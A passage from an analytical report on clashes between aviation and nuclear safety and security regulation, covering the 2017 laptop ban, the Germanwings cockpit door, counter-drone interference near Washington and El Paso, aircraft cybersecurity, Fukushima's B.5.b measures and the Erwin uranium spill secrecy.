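EASA responded first, issuing a safety bulletin about two weeks after the ban began. The bulletin recommended that devices with lithium batteries preferably be carried in the cabin. Where a ban made that impossible, airlines should include the extra batteries in their risk assessments. It also said passengers should switch computers off completely and protect them from being turned on by accident. The bulletin was not mandatory and did not mention the American or British orders. A European pilots' association had already warned that a battery fire in the hold would more than likely be catastrophic.

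Airlines had other objections to the ban. *Extending Laptop Ban on Hold, But Not Off the Table* (Jackman, 2017) quotes the head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, who found it hard to see how the ban was effective and complained of severe commercial distortions. At the end of May, the Department of Homeland Security was still considering extending the ban to flights from Europe, which would have affected many more passengers.

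ICAO's governing Council had meanwhile received an informal briefing on the restrictions, according to a later paper for ICAO's dangerous goods panel. The panel writes the rules on hazardous items aboard aircraft, and in late April one of its working groups adopted precautions much like EASA's. ICAO also set up a Cargo Safety Group of experts in fields including airworthiness, flight operations, dangerous goods and security. The Council's president said that governments had to weigh the security risks against the safety risks, as reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Urges ‘Balanced’ Approach on Proposed Laptop Restrictions* (2017).

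The group held its second meeting in Paris from 19 to 21 July, straight after ICAO's security experts met to discuss hidden bombs. The chair of the security meeting briefed the group. The experts had agreed that countermeasures should deal with all kinds of concealment, not just in electronic devices, and that screeners using ordinary X-ray machines should examine devices separately. They were recommending better searches of laptops rather than moving them out of the cabin.

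The group also heard that some airlines had asked connecting passengers to pack their devices at the start of the journey, to save time at the transfer airport. As a side effect that the ban's designers may not have expected, the devices travelled in the holds of feeder flights that the ban did not cover, some perhaps on aircraft with different fire protection.

By then the United States was already replacing the ban. In late June, the Department of Homeland Security announced stricter screening for all commercial flights to the country. A TSA official later told Congress that the measures covered more than 280 airports in 105 countries (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Raising the Standard*, 2018). The department lifted the ban at each of the ten airports once that airport complied, and finished before the end of July, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

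The US government then argued for the opposite rule. On 17 July the FAA told airlines that passengers should carry devices with lithium batteries in the cabin rather than check them. The Cargo Safety Group agreed a few days later, and in October the United States asked ICAO's dangerous goods panel to keep large devices out of checked baggage unless the airline approved.

Stubblefield's paper also explains why the FAA rejected milder options. Passengers could not be expected to know that shampoo is a dangerous good, so a ban on packing it with a laptop would fail. Different rules for different aircraft would confuse people, and airlines often change aircraft at the last minute. Airlines could collect the devices and carry them in fire-resistant containers, but this would be slow and costly, and passengers would worry about theft. The FAA also decided against having baggage screeners look for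 laptops packed with dangerous goods, partly because this safety measure would have weakened security by distracting them from looking for bombs.

The panel rejected the proposal. Jackman (2018), in *More Study Needed*, reports that most members considered it premature. They wanted more analysis of how likely a fire in the cargo hold was, doubted that airlines could manage the approvals, and asked whether the conclusions still applied now that the ban had ended. A minority thought that even a remote chance of losing an airliner called for immediate action. The panel decided to wait for guidance from ICAO's Council.

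More data did not settle much. In 2018 ICAO asked governments for device incidents since 2007. Fifty-eight countries replied, often incompletely, and listed 332 incidents in cabins, 117 in checked bags and 586 at airports. IATA surveyed about 400 airlines, of which 36 answered and only 17 gave incident figures. Those 17 knew of one case in a checked bag in five years, in 2014. ICAO's *Risks Associated with the Carriage of Portable Electronic Devices* (2018) reports both sets of results.

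Today's rules are close to those before the ban. The 2025–2026 edition of ICAO's instructions still allows passengers to put devices with lithium batteries in checked baggage, with some conditions and exceptions. More recent concern has been about battery fires in the cabin. In October 2025 the dangerous goods panel considered a paper, published by ICAO, that proposed new limits on power banks because of these fires.

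### Was the ban a mistake?

Neither the FAA nor ICAO attributed any accident to the ban, but this is weak evidence of whether the fire estimate was right. Under the assumptions above, and with the tenfold rise, the chance of even one hold fire on the affected flights in four months was about 7 per cent (6,700 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000), so four months without a fire were likely whether or not the estimate was right. For much the same reason, the absence of a laptop bombing doesn't show that the ban worked.

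The TSA had a better case for the ban than its critics allowed at the time. In 2016 a suspected suicide bomber had set off a bomb hidden in a computer beside the window of an airliner leaving Mogadishu. The explosion blew him out of the aircraft, which was still able to land. Security experts told reporters that a device in checked baggage would go through more screening for explosives, and that an attacker could not place it against the cabin wall. A bomb in the hold can still destroy an aircraft, as one did to Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, so the ban could reduce the risk but not eliminate it. But the TSA did not need a perfect measure. It chose one that it could apply within days, limited it to ten airports, and dropped it when better screening was available. The ban also did not require passengers to do anything that the safety rules prohibited.

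People with better access to information about the threat seem to have taken it seriously. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation had held a closed hearing on threats, and its *TSA Modernization Act* (2018) called explosives disguised as personal electronics one of the TSA's leading concerns. In a speech at the House hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat attacked the administration's border wall and travel ban but spoke of the recent threat from large devices as a fact.

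People without access to the intelligence had to take the case for the ban on trust. Aviation Week's *EASA's safety warning raises most important question on electronic carry-on bans*, an editor's comment from April 2017, asked whether the ban reduced a probably very small risk while increasing a more likely one. This was the right question, but the editor could assess only the danger from lithium batteries, because the intelligence on the bomb threat was not public. EASA's bulletin had the same limitation. It could recommend carrying devices in the cabin because of the fire risk, but without a view on whether a bomb was more likely there.

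The timing of the tests is harder to defend. They required ten suitcases, some laptops and a heater, and the laboratory had a progress report ready by 22 June, three months after the order. An emergency may justify acting before such tests are done, but it does not explain why nobody had done them earlier. The rules already allowed laptops in the hold, and a laptop bomb had been an obvious possibility at least since the Mogadishu attack.

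A single agency for safety and security would have had the same gap in its data, because the missing research was a safety matter and the FAA had not done it before 2017. The division between the TSA and the FAA may have made the gap easier to overlook. GAO examined 43 reviews of TSA directives from January 2017 to March 2019 and found that the teams brought in the TSA's own policy, operations and legal staff, and usually its intelligence analysts. GAO named the State Department and the National Security Council, but not the FAA, among the outside bodies that the TSA consulted as needed. The list may not be complete, and GAO was mainly asking about consultation with airlines.

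Separating safety from security regulation also had an advantage. The FAA published test results that made another federal agency's order look dangerous, and advised airlines against the practice within four months of the order. An agency that had imposed the ban might have been slower to do either.

A deadline for the FAA's tests would probably have helped more than merging the FAA and the TSA. Emergency measures already go to the oversight board, which could have required the FAA's test results before letting the ban continue beyond 90 days. In October 2018, Congress instead required the TSA to tell three congressional committees, within three days of issuing an emergency order for flights to the United States, how far it had consulted the airlines and other interested parties. The TSA could meet that requirement by consulting the FAA even if the FAA had tested nothing.

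## Cockpit doors, counter-drone systems and aircraft cybersecurity

The laptop ban was one agency's security order, and it created a fire risk that another agency could have measured beforehand. Safety and security can also conflict in ways that no fire test would reveal. A security measure can work as designed but help someone its designers did not have in mind, as a locked cockpit door did in 2015. A security team can interfere with the equipment that keeps aircraft apart, as happened near Washington in 2025. When the danger is a hacker inside an aircraft's software, safety and security regulators can both claim responsibility for it, or each can leave part of it to the other.

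### The lock on the cockpit door

Airliners have had reinforced cockpit doors since the September 11 attacks. The lock is difficult to design because it must let the cabin crew reach pilots who have collapsed but keep hijackers out. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes the lock on an Airbus A320 flown by Germanwings, an airline owned by Lufthansa.

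A flight attendant who wants to enter the cockpit types a code on a keypad, which sounds a buzzer inside for one second. The pilots check a camera picture and hold a switch at UNLOCK to let the person in. If they do nothing, the door stays locked. If they move the switch to LOCK, the keypad stops working for five minutes, and they can restart that period at any time.

An emergency code can open the cockpit door if the pilots are unconscious. Entering it sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit touches the switch during that time, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot can cancel the request by selecting LOCK. The lock releases if it loses power, unlike the electric locks that trapped workers at a nuclear plant in 1977.

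The table compares this design, in the middle row, with two simpler ones.

| Design of the lock | Hijacker in the cabin | Both pilots unconscious | Pilot alone inside who intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency code | Stays out | Crew stay out | Crew stay out |
| Emergency code that pilots can cancel | Stays out if a pilot reacts within 15 seconds | Crew get in | Crew stay out |
| Emergency code that pilots cannot cancel | Gets in if he can make somebody reveal the code | Crew get in | Crew get in |

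None of the options in the table gives the right result in every case. Somebody must have the final say over the lock, and the A320's designers gave it to whoever was in the cockpit.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit half an hour after take-off. Within 30 seconds of the door closing, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest altitude he could select. He had briefly tried the same setting while alone in the cockpit that morning, on the flight to Barcelona.

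About four minutes after the captain left the cockpit, someone entered an ordinary access request on the keypad, and the buzzer sounded for a second. The co-pilot did not respond to the buzzer, four calls on the cabin telephone, knocking or air traffic controllers. The cockpit recorder picked up no 15-second emergency signal, so either nobody entered the emergency code or the co-pilot had already disabled the keypad. Moving the switch once would have disabled the keypad for five of the remaining six and a half minutes. Near the end, the recorder picked up violent blows on the door. The door held, and the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

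The same feature had worked in passengers' favour in 2012, when the captain of a JetBlue flight became incoherent and walked out of the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. The original captain then ran back and tried his entry code. Passengers eventually restrained him in the galley, and the aircraft landed safely.

A safety regulator wrote the cockpit door standard, so the Germanwings crash is hard to blame on the separation of safety from security. Soon after the September 11 attacks, the US Secretary of Transportation assembled a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants. The team judged the safety risks of a stronger door to be small compared with the risk of another hijacking. The FAA, which then still regulated aviation security, agreed and became the first regulator to require the doors. ICAO put a similar requirement in its annex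 on aircraft operations, and Europe followed.

Regulators later adjusted the rules to deal with accidental dangers: sudden loss of cabin pressure, incapacitated pilots, rescue after a crash and faulty locks. They also had evidence of a threat from inside the cockpit but, according to the BEA, never fully considered it. The BEA's list of cases in which a pilot acted deliberately, may have done so, or was mentally disturbed includes five fatal crashes between 1982 and 1999, which killed 390 people. In November 2013, 16 months before the Germanwings crash, a Mozambican airliner crashed and killed 33 people after its autopilot was set to descend to the ground while the captain was alone in the cockpit. The recording has repeated knocking, as the Germanwings recording does.

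### Why the investigators left the door alone

The BEA made 11 recommendations, none of them about the door. It considered fingerprint readers, a key for the departing pilot to carry, and moving the door back so that the toilet would be on the pilots' side. It concluded that each would weaken security or add cost for little security benefit, and that an attack from the cabin remained the greater threat. One airline already used a second barrier to close off the area around the toilet, but that would not have prevented the crash, because the remaining pilot could still have locked the cockpit.

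The recommendations dealt mainly with how a seriously ill pilot was able to fly. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks earlier and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the airline nor the authorities knew. The investigators wanted closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and less financial hardship for pilots who lose their licences.

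The BEA also questioned a calculation behind pilots' medical certificates. Aviation doctors generally accept a chance of about 1% a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. This resembles the reasoning about two cooling pumps, and it fails in the same way if one pilot wants to crash or the other is locked outside. The BEA said the target for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash should be 0.01% or lower, at least a hundred times stricter, and acknowledged that this might be hard to meet.

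Within three days of the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent precaution. A flight attendant would therefore enter whenever a pilot left. The attendant could open the door, and their presence might stop a suicidal pilot, though not always. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his plane into the ground, killing 44 people, and his co-pilot was in the cockpit but could not stop him.

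The two-person rule also put an extra person behind the locked door. An EASA task force noted that airlines in many countries had already used the practice widely without reported problems, and in July 2015 it recommended keeping the rule and evaluating it after a year. That November, however, a German task force reported that unions representing German pilots and flight attendants had suggested dropping it. EASA relaxed its advice in 2016, letting airlines decide from their own risk assessments, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. A year's experience could not have settled whether to keep the rule, because deliberate crashes and attacks by flight attendants are so rare that a year without either was likely with or without it.

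### False collision alerts near Washington

Soldiers and federal agents can stop a drone by jamming its controls, taking it over or destroying it. They do this in airspace that other aircraft also use, and their equipment can affect more than the drone.

In the first week of March 2025, pilots approaching Washington National airport received false collision warnings. The warnings came from TCAS, a system on each aircraft that locates others by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. According to a letter from two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), TCAS gave ten false instructions, and three aircraft broke off their landings. A collision near the same airport had killed 67 people in January.

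FAA specialists traced the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. The FAA told congressional staff that it had approved the equipment beforehand, but only within a certain range of radio frequencies and with filters to protect neighbouring frequencies. The FAA said the Secret Service agreed to these limits but broke them, and did not give the required notice before switching the equipment on.

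Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees aviation, gave a similar account at a hearing. He says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* that the Navy was also involved and that the FAA had already warned both agencies. FlightGlobal reports that the warning was about using the same frequency band as TCAS, and that the acting head of the FAA confirmed Cruz's account. Flying reports that the Secret Service denied it, saying that it had tested no drone systems in the Washington area on 1 March and that it coordinates with the FAA. The denial may not fully contradict Cruz's account, because it covers only tests on that day, and the House letter had asked whether the Secret Service was running a test or responding to a possible drone.

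By the FAA's account, the problem was enforcement rather than a lack of consultation. The safety regulator knew about the danger, set limits that would have prevented it and got the operator to agree to them, but had no way to make sure the operator kept to them.

### The closure of El Paso's airspace

Eleven months later, the FAA closed airspace near El Paso, Texas, after warning that it would. The Pentagon wanted to test a laser there against drones flown by Mexican drug cartels, and the FAA wanted to be sure that the laser would not endanger airliners. The two had a meeting scheduled for later in February 2026, but the Pentagon wanted to go ahead sooner, according to unnamed sources cited in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026). According to internal FAA emails reviewed by other reporters, a senior FAA lawyer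 repeatedly told Pentagon and border officials that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated use of the laser stopped.

Customs and Border Protection had borrowed a counter-drone laser from the Pentagon and fired it without coordinating with the FAA, a source told the Associated Press in a report carried by Fortune (2026). The target turned out to be Mylar balloons. Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso for what it said would be ten days.

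The FAA reopened the airspace the next morning. By then airlines had cancelled 14 flights and some medical evacuation flights had had to take other routes, so the closure itself created safety risks. The mayor learned of the closure only after the FAA had issued the alert. The administration at first attributed the closure to a cartel drone, and said the head of the FAA had not consulted the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security before ordering it. If the emails are accurate, the FAA had at least warned both.

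About two weeks later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone that the border agency was flying without having told them. The FAA then closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). Two security organisations had failed to talk to each other, and the safety regulator dealt with the consequences.

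### Who could stop the laser?

The U.S. Code section *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* gives the Pentagon its power to shoot down drones in the United States. The Pentagon must coordinate with the FAA before using this power in a way that might affect aviation safety. If the Secretary of Transportation gives notice that the Pentagon's methods would harm civil aviation safety, the Pentagon must consult on how to reduce the harm, but the law does not let the Secretary or the FAA forbid the methods. On the day of the Fort Hancock closure, a Pentagon official told senators that the law did not require the FAA's approval. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service and the border agency, has a separate statute that also requires coordination.

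The TSA is under a stricter rule, because an airworthiness objection from the FAA blocks its measures unless the Secretary of Transportation approves them. The FAA had no such veto over the laser at El Paso, but it controlled the airspace, so it kept aircraft out. A regulator whose only real power is to close an airport must either do very little or do far more than is needed.

The dispute led to tests of the laser that provided the missing evidence. Officials from the FAA and other agencies watched them on 7 and 8 March at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that testers fired the laser for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, and flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that it would not fire. At one point it shut down unexpectedly because it had detected an airliner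 miles away, approaching Albuquerque. Defence officials said the tests showed that the shut-off worked and that the laser did not damage the 767.

In April the FAA (2026) announced that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft and that the agency had signed a safety agreement with the Pentagon. Neither side released the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FAA can now halt an operation or has only a firmer promise of coordination. The published findings concern airliners and do not address the confusion at Fort Hancock, where the laser hit what the soldiers were aiming at.

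The laser was in regular use by September. Military officials told CBS News that it had shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). In December 2025, Congress agreed to let more law enforcement agencies bring down drones if they have the proper training. Coordination will probably get harder, because each of these agencies will also have to know and follow the FAA's limits.

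### Who protects an aircraft's software?

Tampering with an airliner's flight software is a security matter because it is deliberate. It can also make the aircraft unfit to fly, which is an airworthiness matter. Safety and security regulators therefore both have good grounds for writing the rules.

In 2014 two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published matching versions of a process for manufacturers to protect aircraft from electronic attack, called DO-326A and ED-202A. The manufacturer decides which systems to protect and works out how an attacker could reach them electronically. It then estimates how badly each attack could affect the flight, adds protection where the risk is too high, and gives the certifying authority evidence that the protection works. The process covers malicious software but not physical attacks, so the designer has to protect equipment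 in the electronics bay from infected files but leaves bombs to airport screeners.

The FAA has applied such requirements one design at a time, through "special conditions" like those it set for the Boeing 787. EASA added a general requirement to its standard for large aeroplanes in 2020. In August 2024 the FAA proposed a similar rule for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and took comments until October. Until such a rule takes effect, manufacturers have to meet special conditions for each new design that needs them.

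In March 2023 the TSA used an emergency amendment, the type of order it had used to impose the laptop ban on foreign airlines, to set cybersecurity requirements for certain airports and airlines. They had to control access, watch for intruders, install security updates and separate their networks so that operations could continue if an office system was compromised. They also had to submit their plans to the TSA for approval.

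These requirements concern an organisation's networks rather than an aircraft's design, but software can move from those networks to the aircraft. Suppose an airline keeps flight software on a server, and a mechanic copies it to a laptop and loads it into an aircraft. The TSA's requirements could cover the server's network, and the aircraft's certification covers its defences against a bad file. The laptop could fall under both sets of rules, or the TSA and the agency that certifies the aircraft could each assume that the other had dealt with it.

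In the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, Congress gave the FAA exclusive authority to write regulations on the cybersecurity of civil aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances, and let it decide which other agencies to consult. The TSA can still regulate the networks of airlines and airports. Manufacturers now know whose rules apply to their aircraft, but airlines still have to satisfy both agencies, and the laptop is still close to the boundary between the two agencies' authority.

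The European Union regulates aviation organisations as well as aircraft. Its information security rules, Part-IS, began to apply to designers, manufacturers and airports in October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services in February 2026. Each organisation must identify and reduce information security risks that could affect aviation safety, which would include risks from laptops, regardless of who owns them. It must also detect and report incidents.

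European airlines were already subject to cybersecurity requirements under aviation security law. The EU left authority divided between safety and security regulators, and it treats compliance with those requirements as equivalent to compliance with Part-IS, except for the duty to report incidents. This spares airlines duplicate work, but it also means that the safety regulator relies on security inspectors to notice risks to flight, which they may not be trained to look for. A country can also assign oversight of Part-IS to a body other than its aviation safety authority, as long as the two coordinate.

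Article 88 of Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety, underlies these arrangements. It requires the European Commission, EASA and the member states to cooperate on security, including cybersecurity, wherever safety and security depend on each other. When a security problem is urgent, EASA can require a fix to a vulnerable aircraft design after getting the Commission's agreement and consulting the member states. The article provides no general way to decide who prevails when safety and security authorities disagree.

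### Would a duty to consult have helped?

Consultation suited the counter-drone cases best, because the FAA knew about the danger in advance and could explain it. The security agencies already had a duty to coordinate, but coordination failed twice. At El Paso, a duty to wait would have worked better. It would have barred use of the laser near an airport until the FAA had seen it tested, except against an immediate threat. The tests took two days. Near Washington, the FAA had already set limits, but somebody needed to check the equipment's frequencies before the Secret Service switched it on.

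Such a duty would probably not have prevented the Germanwings crash. The FAA had consulted pilots, flight attendants, airlines and designers about the door, and it was responsible for both safety and security at the time. They needed somebody to ask what would happen if the attacker was the person controlling the switch. Even then they might have chosen the same door, as the BEA in effect did after the crash, but they could have introduced the two-person rule or closer medical checks years earlier.

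For aircraft software, consultation could make both agencies aware of the mechanic's laptop, but someone with authority over both would still have to decide which one should write the rule for it.

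## When security secrecy keeps safety information from those who need it

The FAA could object to the laser near El Paso because it knew about the laser. People who manage accident risks cannot prepare for a danger if they are not allowed to read the document that describes it. Governments often have good reasons to restrict such documents. But a reactor that has lost its electricity is in the same danger whether an aircraft or a flood caused the loss, so a plan written for an attack may be what its operators need in an accident.

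Officials can also receive restricted information and do nothing with it, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before the Fukushima accident of 2011. Secrecy contributed, but probably less than the regulator's belief that Japanese plants would not lose all their power. A uranium spill in Tennessee in 2006 did far less harm but is a clearer example of secrecy at fault.

### The American order

Five months after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered US reactor operators to prepare for losing a large part of a plant to fire or explosion. Engineers still call these measures B.5.b, after the section of the order that required them. The NRC was worried about aircraft attacks, but operators had to plan for large fires and explosions from any cause. They had to be able to keep the reactor core and stored spent fuel cool and the containment intact, using readily available equipment.

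The order was designated Safeguards Information, so the public could not read it, but some of its content came out later. According to *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, a January 2012 report in the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, guidance from 2006 called for plants to keep portable batteries and containers of compressed air, write procedures for operating vent valves and cooling systems by hand, and train operators to follow them.

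These measures would help in any long power loss. The systems that cool a reactor after a shutdown need electricity to run pumps or control valves. With a portable battery, staff can read the water level in the reactor and open a valve that releases steam. This can lower the reactor's pressure enough for a fire engine to pump water in. The steam raises the pressure in the containment, and staff can use compressed air to open a vent before it gets too high. Staff who have never practised these steps have to work them out while the reactor's water is boiling away.

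### What Japan's regulator did with it

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The NRC gave NISA staff detailed briefings on the B.5.b measures in 2006 and 2008. NISA looked at ways to apply them in Japan but did not tell the power companies or the government's Atomic Energy Commission about them. Asahi Shimbun reports that NISA did not see a total power failure as an imminent threat.

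On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside electricity to Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and much of the battery supply, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by parliament judged in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) that the accident may have been preventable if NISA had passed on B.5.b and TEPCO had put the measures in place. The commission gave NISA's failure to pass on B.5.b as an example of the regulators' negative attitude to new knowledge from overseas.

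The dates also suggest that secrecy was not the main cause. In April 2008 the NRC published a proposal to turn the requirement into a general rule. It issued the final rule in March 2009, in the same rulemaking that made operators look for conflicts between safety and security. Anybody could therefore read about the requirement, though not the order itself, for nearly three years before the accident. Japanese manufacturers were already designing for it in reactors they wanted to sell in the United States. But NISA still did not tell the power companies about it, and TEPCO did not find out on its own, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a study by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences.

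TEPCO came to much the same conclusion about itself in *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012), which lists the clues the company missed, including the 2008 notice, several industry studies, and a public report for Congress that recommended water sprays able to cool spent fuel in a badly damaged building. Although such clues are easier to recognise after an accident, there were many of them.

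NISA and TEPCO had other reasons for not acting. NISA had told operators they did not have to consider a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked the operators to write the report explaining why. Japanese guidance required reactors to withstand only a short blackout, which officials took to mean 30 minutes. TEPCO opposed new safety rules because they could interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Takeda (2013), in *Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident on Nuclear Security*, adds that NISA was busy with minor accidents and moved its staff between posts so often that they depended on the power companies' expertise.

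Secrecy made NISA's mistake harder to correct. Few people outside NISA knew about the briefings, so hardly anybody could ask why it had not acted. One official at the Atomic Energy Commission learned of the briefings only after the accident, from a former NRC chairman. It probably also mattered that B.5.b was a security measure. TEPCO thought it might have found B.5.b by following other countries' security rules more closely, but an engineer worried about floods had little reason to read those rules.

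NISA could have ordered every plant to prepare for a long blackout and to buy batteries, pumps and compressed air, without mentioning aircraft or the American briefings. When Asahi Shimbun asked about B.5.b in 2012, an official confirmed that NISA had received the information but declined to give details, at Washington's request. Even if such a request limits what a regulator can explain, the regulator can still tell operators what to do.

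### Would the measures have saved the reactors?

Staff at Fukushima Daiichi improvised much of what B.5.b required. They took batteries from employees' cars, found generators in contractors' warehouses, pumped in water with fire engines and worked out how to vent the containment without power. The plant had fire engines and outside connections for water because Japan had required them at all nuclear plants after an earthquake and fire at another TEPCO plant in 2007.

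The plant had no plan for using the fire engines to cool a reactor. Neither the shift team nor the firefighters realised that the site superintendent had made them responsible for connecting one at Unit 1, according to the National Academy of Sciences committee. At Unit 2, somebody supplied two-volt batteries for the relief valves instead of 12-volt ones. A manual and a few drills would probably have prevented both problems.

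The committee also estimates when damage to each core began and when staff first got water into the reactor from outside. The times below are in hours after the earthquake. The tsunami knocked out most of the power within the first hour.

| Reactor | Core damage began | First water pumped in |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 to 7 | 15 |
| Unit 3 | 36 to 40 | 43 |
| Unit 2 | 75 to 85 | 77 |

To save Unit 1, staff would have had to pump in water at least eight hours sooner, which would have been difficult even with B.5.b. The National Research Council committee concluded that operators with no power at all have a few hours at most, and that even backup batteries already on site may take too long to install. At Unit 3, staff needed to pump in water only three to seven hours sooner, and they had more than a day to prepare. At Unit 2, they had three days to prepare, and the water may have arrived just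 before or just after the damage began.

The three reactors also affected each other. Unit 1 exploded about 25 hours after the earthquake and Unit 3 after about 68 hours. The explosions wrecked temporary water and power connections and injured workers, so failure at Unit 1 could have ruined a good plan for the other two. The tsunami had washed away vehicles and heavy machinery, and would have done the same to any portable pumps stored in its path. An operator planning for one aircraft impact might have bought enough pumps for only one reactor.

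Following B.5.b would therefore probably have made the accident smaller, with a fair chance of saving Unit 2 or Unit 3 and a poor chance of saving Unit 1. Publishing B.5.b might have achieved less on its own, because TEPCO would also have had to act on it. A TEPCO official told Asahi Shimbun that the company could have acted if somebody had given it instructions on the equipment. If so, an order from NISA would have helped more than access to the American document.

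### The spill at Erwin

In Tennessee, the regulator knew about an accident, but its own policy kept the public from finding out. Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution spilled there, and a nuclear chain reaction nearly occurred, according to an Associated Press report copied in Green Nuclear Butterfly's *nrc cover up of potential criticality* (2007). Such a solution can start a chain reaction and give off a burst of radiation if it collects in a deep enough pool, because fewer neutrons escape than from a shallow puddle and more of them split other atoms.

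World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* reports that the spill injured nobody. But the NRC thought a chain reaction would probably have exposed at least one worker to enough radiation to cause acute illness or death. Members of Congress wrote that the NRC's account suggested only luck had prevented a chain reaction. Both statements appear in a New York Times article, which Three Mile Island Alert reproduced as *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*. The plant closed for seven months.

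The public heard nothing about the uranium spill for more than a year. The NRC had agreed in August 2004 with the Office of Naval Reactors, part of the Energy Department, to mark its correspondence with the company "official use only", after somebody found protected information about the Navy's nuclear programme on the NRC's website. It did the same for BWX Technologies in Virginia, the only other company it licensed to make and store highly enriched uranium. CBS News reports that the NRC withdrew more than 1,740 documents from its public archive and also restricted the papers about the policy itself. *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the policy also hid safety records unrelated to the Navy's work.

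Local authorities did not know about the spill either, according to the Knoxville News Sentinel's *Erwin uranium spill cloaked in secrecy* (2007). They could have done little about it once it was over, but knowing how close the plant had come to a chain reaction could have helped the local fire service and hospital prepare for the next accident. Although a chain reaction would mainly endanger people inside the plant, the fire service might have to send a crew, and the hospital might have to treat workers with radiation sickness.

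The spill became public because the NRC must send Congress an annual report on serious incidents, and the policy did not override that duty. The report for 2006 described the spill, and reporters noticed it in May 2007. The local newspaper printed one resident's letter under a headline saying that hiding information from people an accident might affect does not bring security. The letter appears in an NRC list of press coverage.

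The NRC changed course fairly quickly, and on 22 June the Commission told its staff to reconsider what they withheld about the two companies. In July the NRC released an order from earlier that year in which Nuclear Fuel Services agreed to improve its safety culture. The agency said the order did not identify any current security issues, so it had little reason to keep the whole order secret. Because the order was secret, outsiders could not use their right to request a hearing on it.

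On 31 August the Commission overturned the 2004 policy of blanket secrecy. About 1,900 documents written since January 2004 were still unavailable to the public. The Commission told staff to release those that recorded its oversight of the two plants, such as inspection reports, enforcement actions and accounts of incidents, with the sensitive passages blacked out. It also told them to treat future documents containing sensitive information the same way. The NRC expected the review to take about nine months, until May 2008.

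The NRC's responsibility for both safety and security did not help the people of Erwin. Merging the two roles in one regulator makes it easier for safety staff to learn what security staff know, but it does not ensure that either group tells the fire service.

### Published and confidential audits

ICAO audits how well each member government oversees aviation safety and, in a separate programme, how well it oversees aviation security. It publishes each country's safety results, including serious concerns the government has not yet resolved. It keeps the security reports confidential and shares only limited results with other governments.

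When a country's poor safety results are published, foreign regulators can inspect its aircraft more often, airlines can reconsider their partnerships, and journalists can ask the transport minister what went wrong. Security audit results are kept secret, so most of the pressure to fix a poor one has to come from ICAO and other governments, which can complain privately or demand extra screening on flights to their own airports. A minister who would rather not spend money on improvements therefore risks less embarrassment.

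ICAO has a good reason to publish safety audit results but keep security results confidential. A published security failing could help a hijacker choose where to board, whereas publishing a poor safety result doesn't make an engine more likely to fail. Governments may also be more open with auditors who promise confidentiality. However, outsiders can't see the security results, so they can't easily judge whether confidentiality slows improvement. ICAO could reduce this problem by publishing only whether a country had fixed its serious security failings by an agreed date.

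### Withholding a detail and withholding a hazard

Some information about accidents helps attackers. The inquiries into Fukushima showed that losing generators and seawater pumps can destroy a reactor even if nobody touches the reactor itself. Takeda reports that as knowledge of how plants work spread, a committee advising Japan's Atomic Energy Commission worried about this vulnerability. The committee wanted plants to protect such equipment better, and the government began to strengthen security. Keeping the cause of the accident secret would also have hidden it from the operators of every other plant.

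A regulator can usually disclose a hazard while withholding details that would help an attacker. The hazard at Fukushima was that a plant could lose all its electricity for days and its cores could melt. Operators everywhere need to know about that hazard, but an attacker would gain much more from knowing where the backup pumps are, how thick the walls around them are and how long a crew needs to connect them.

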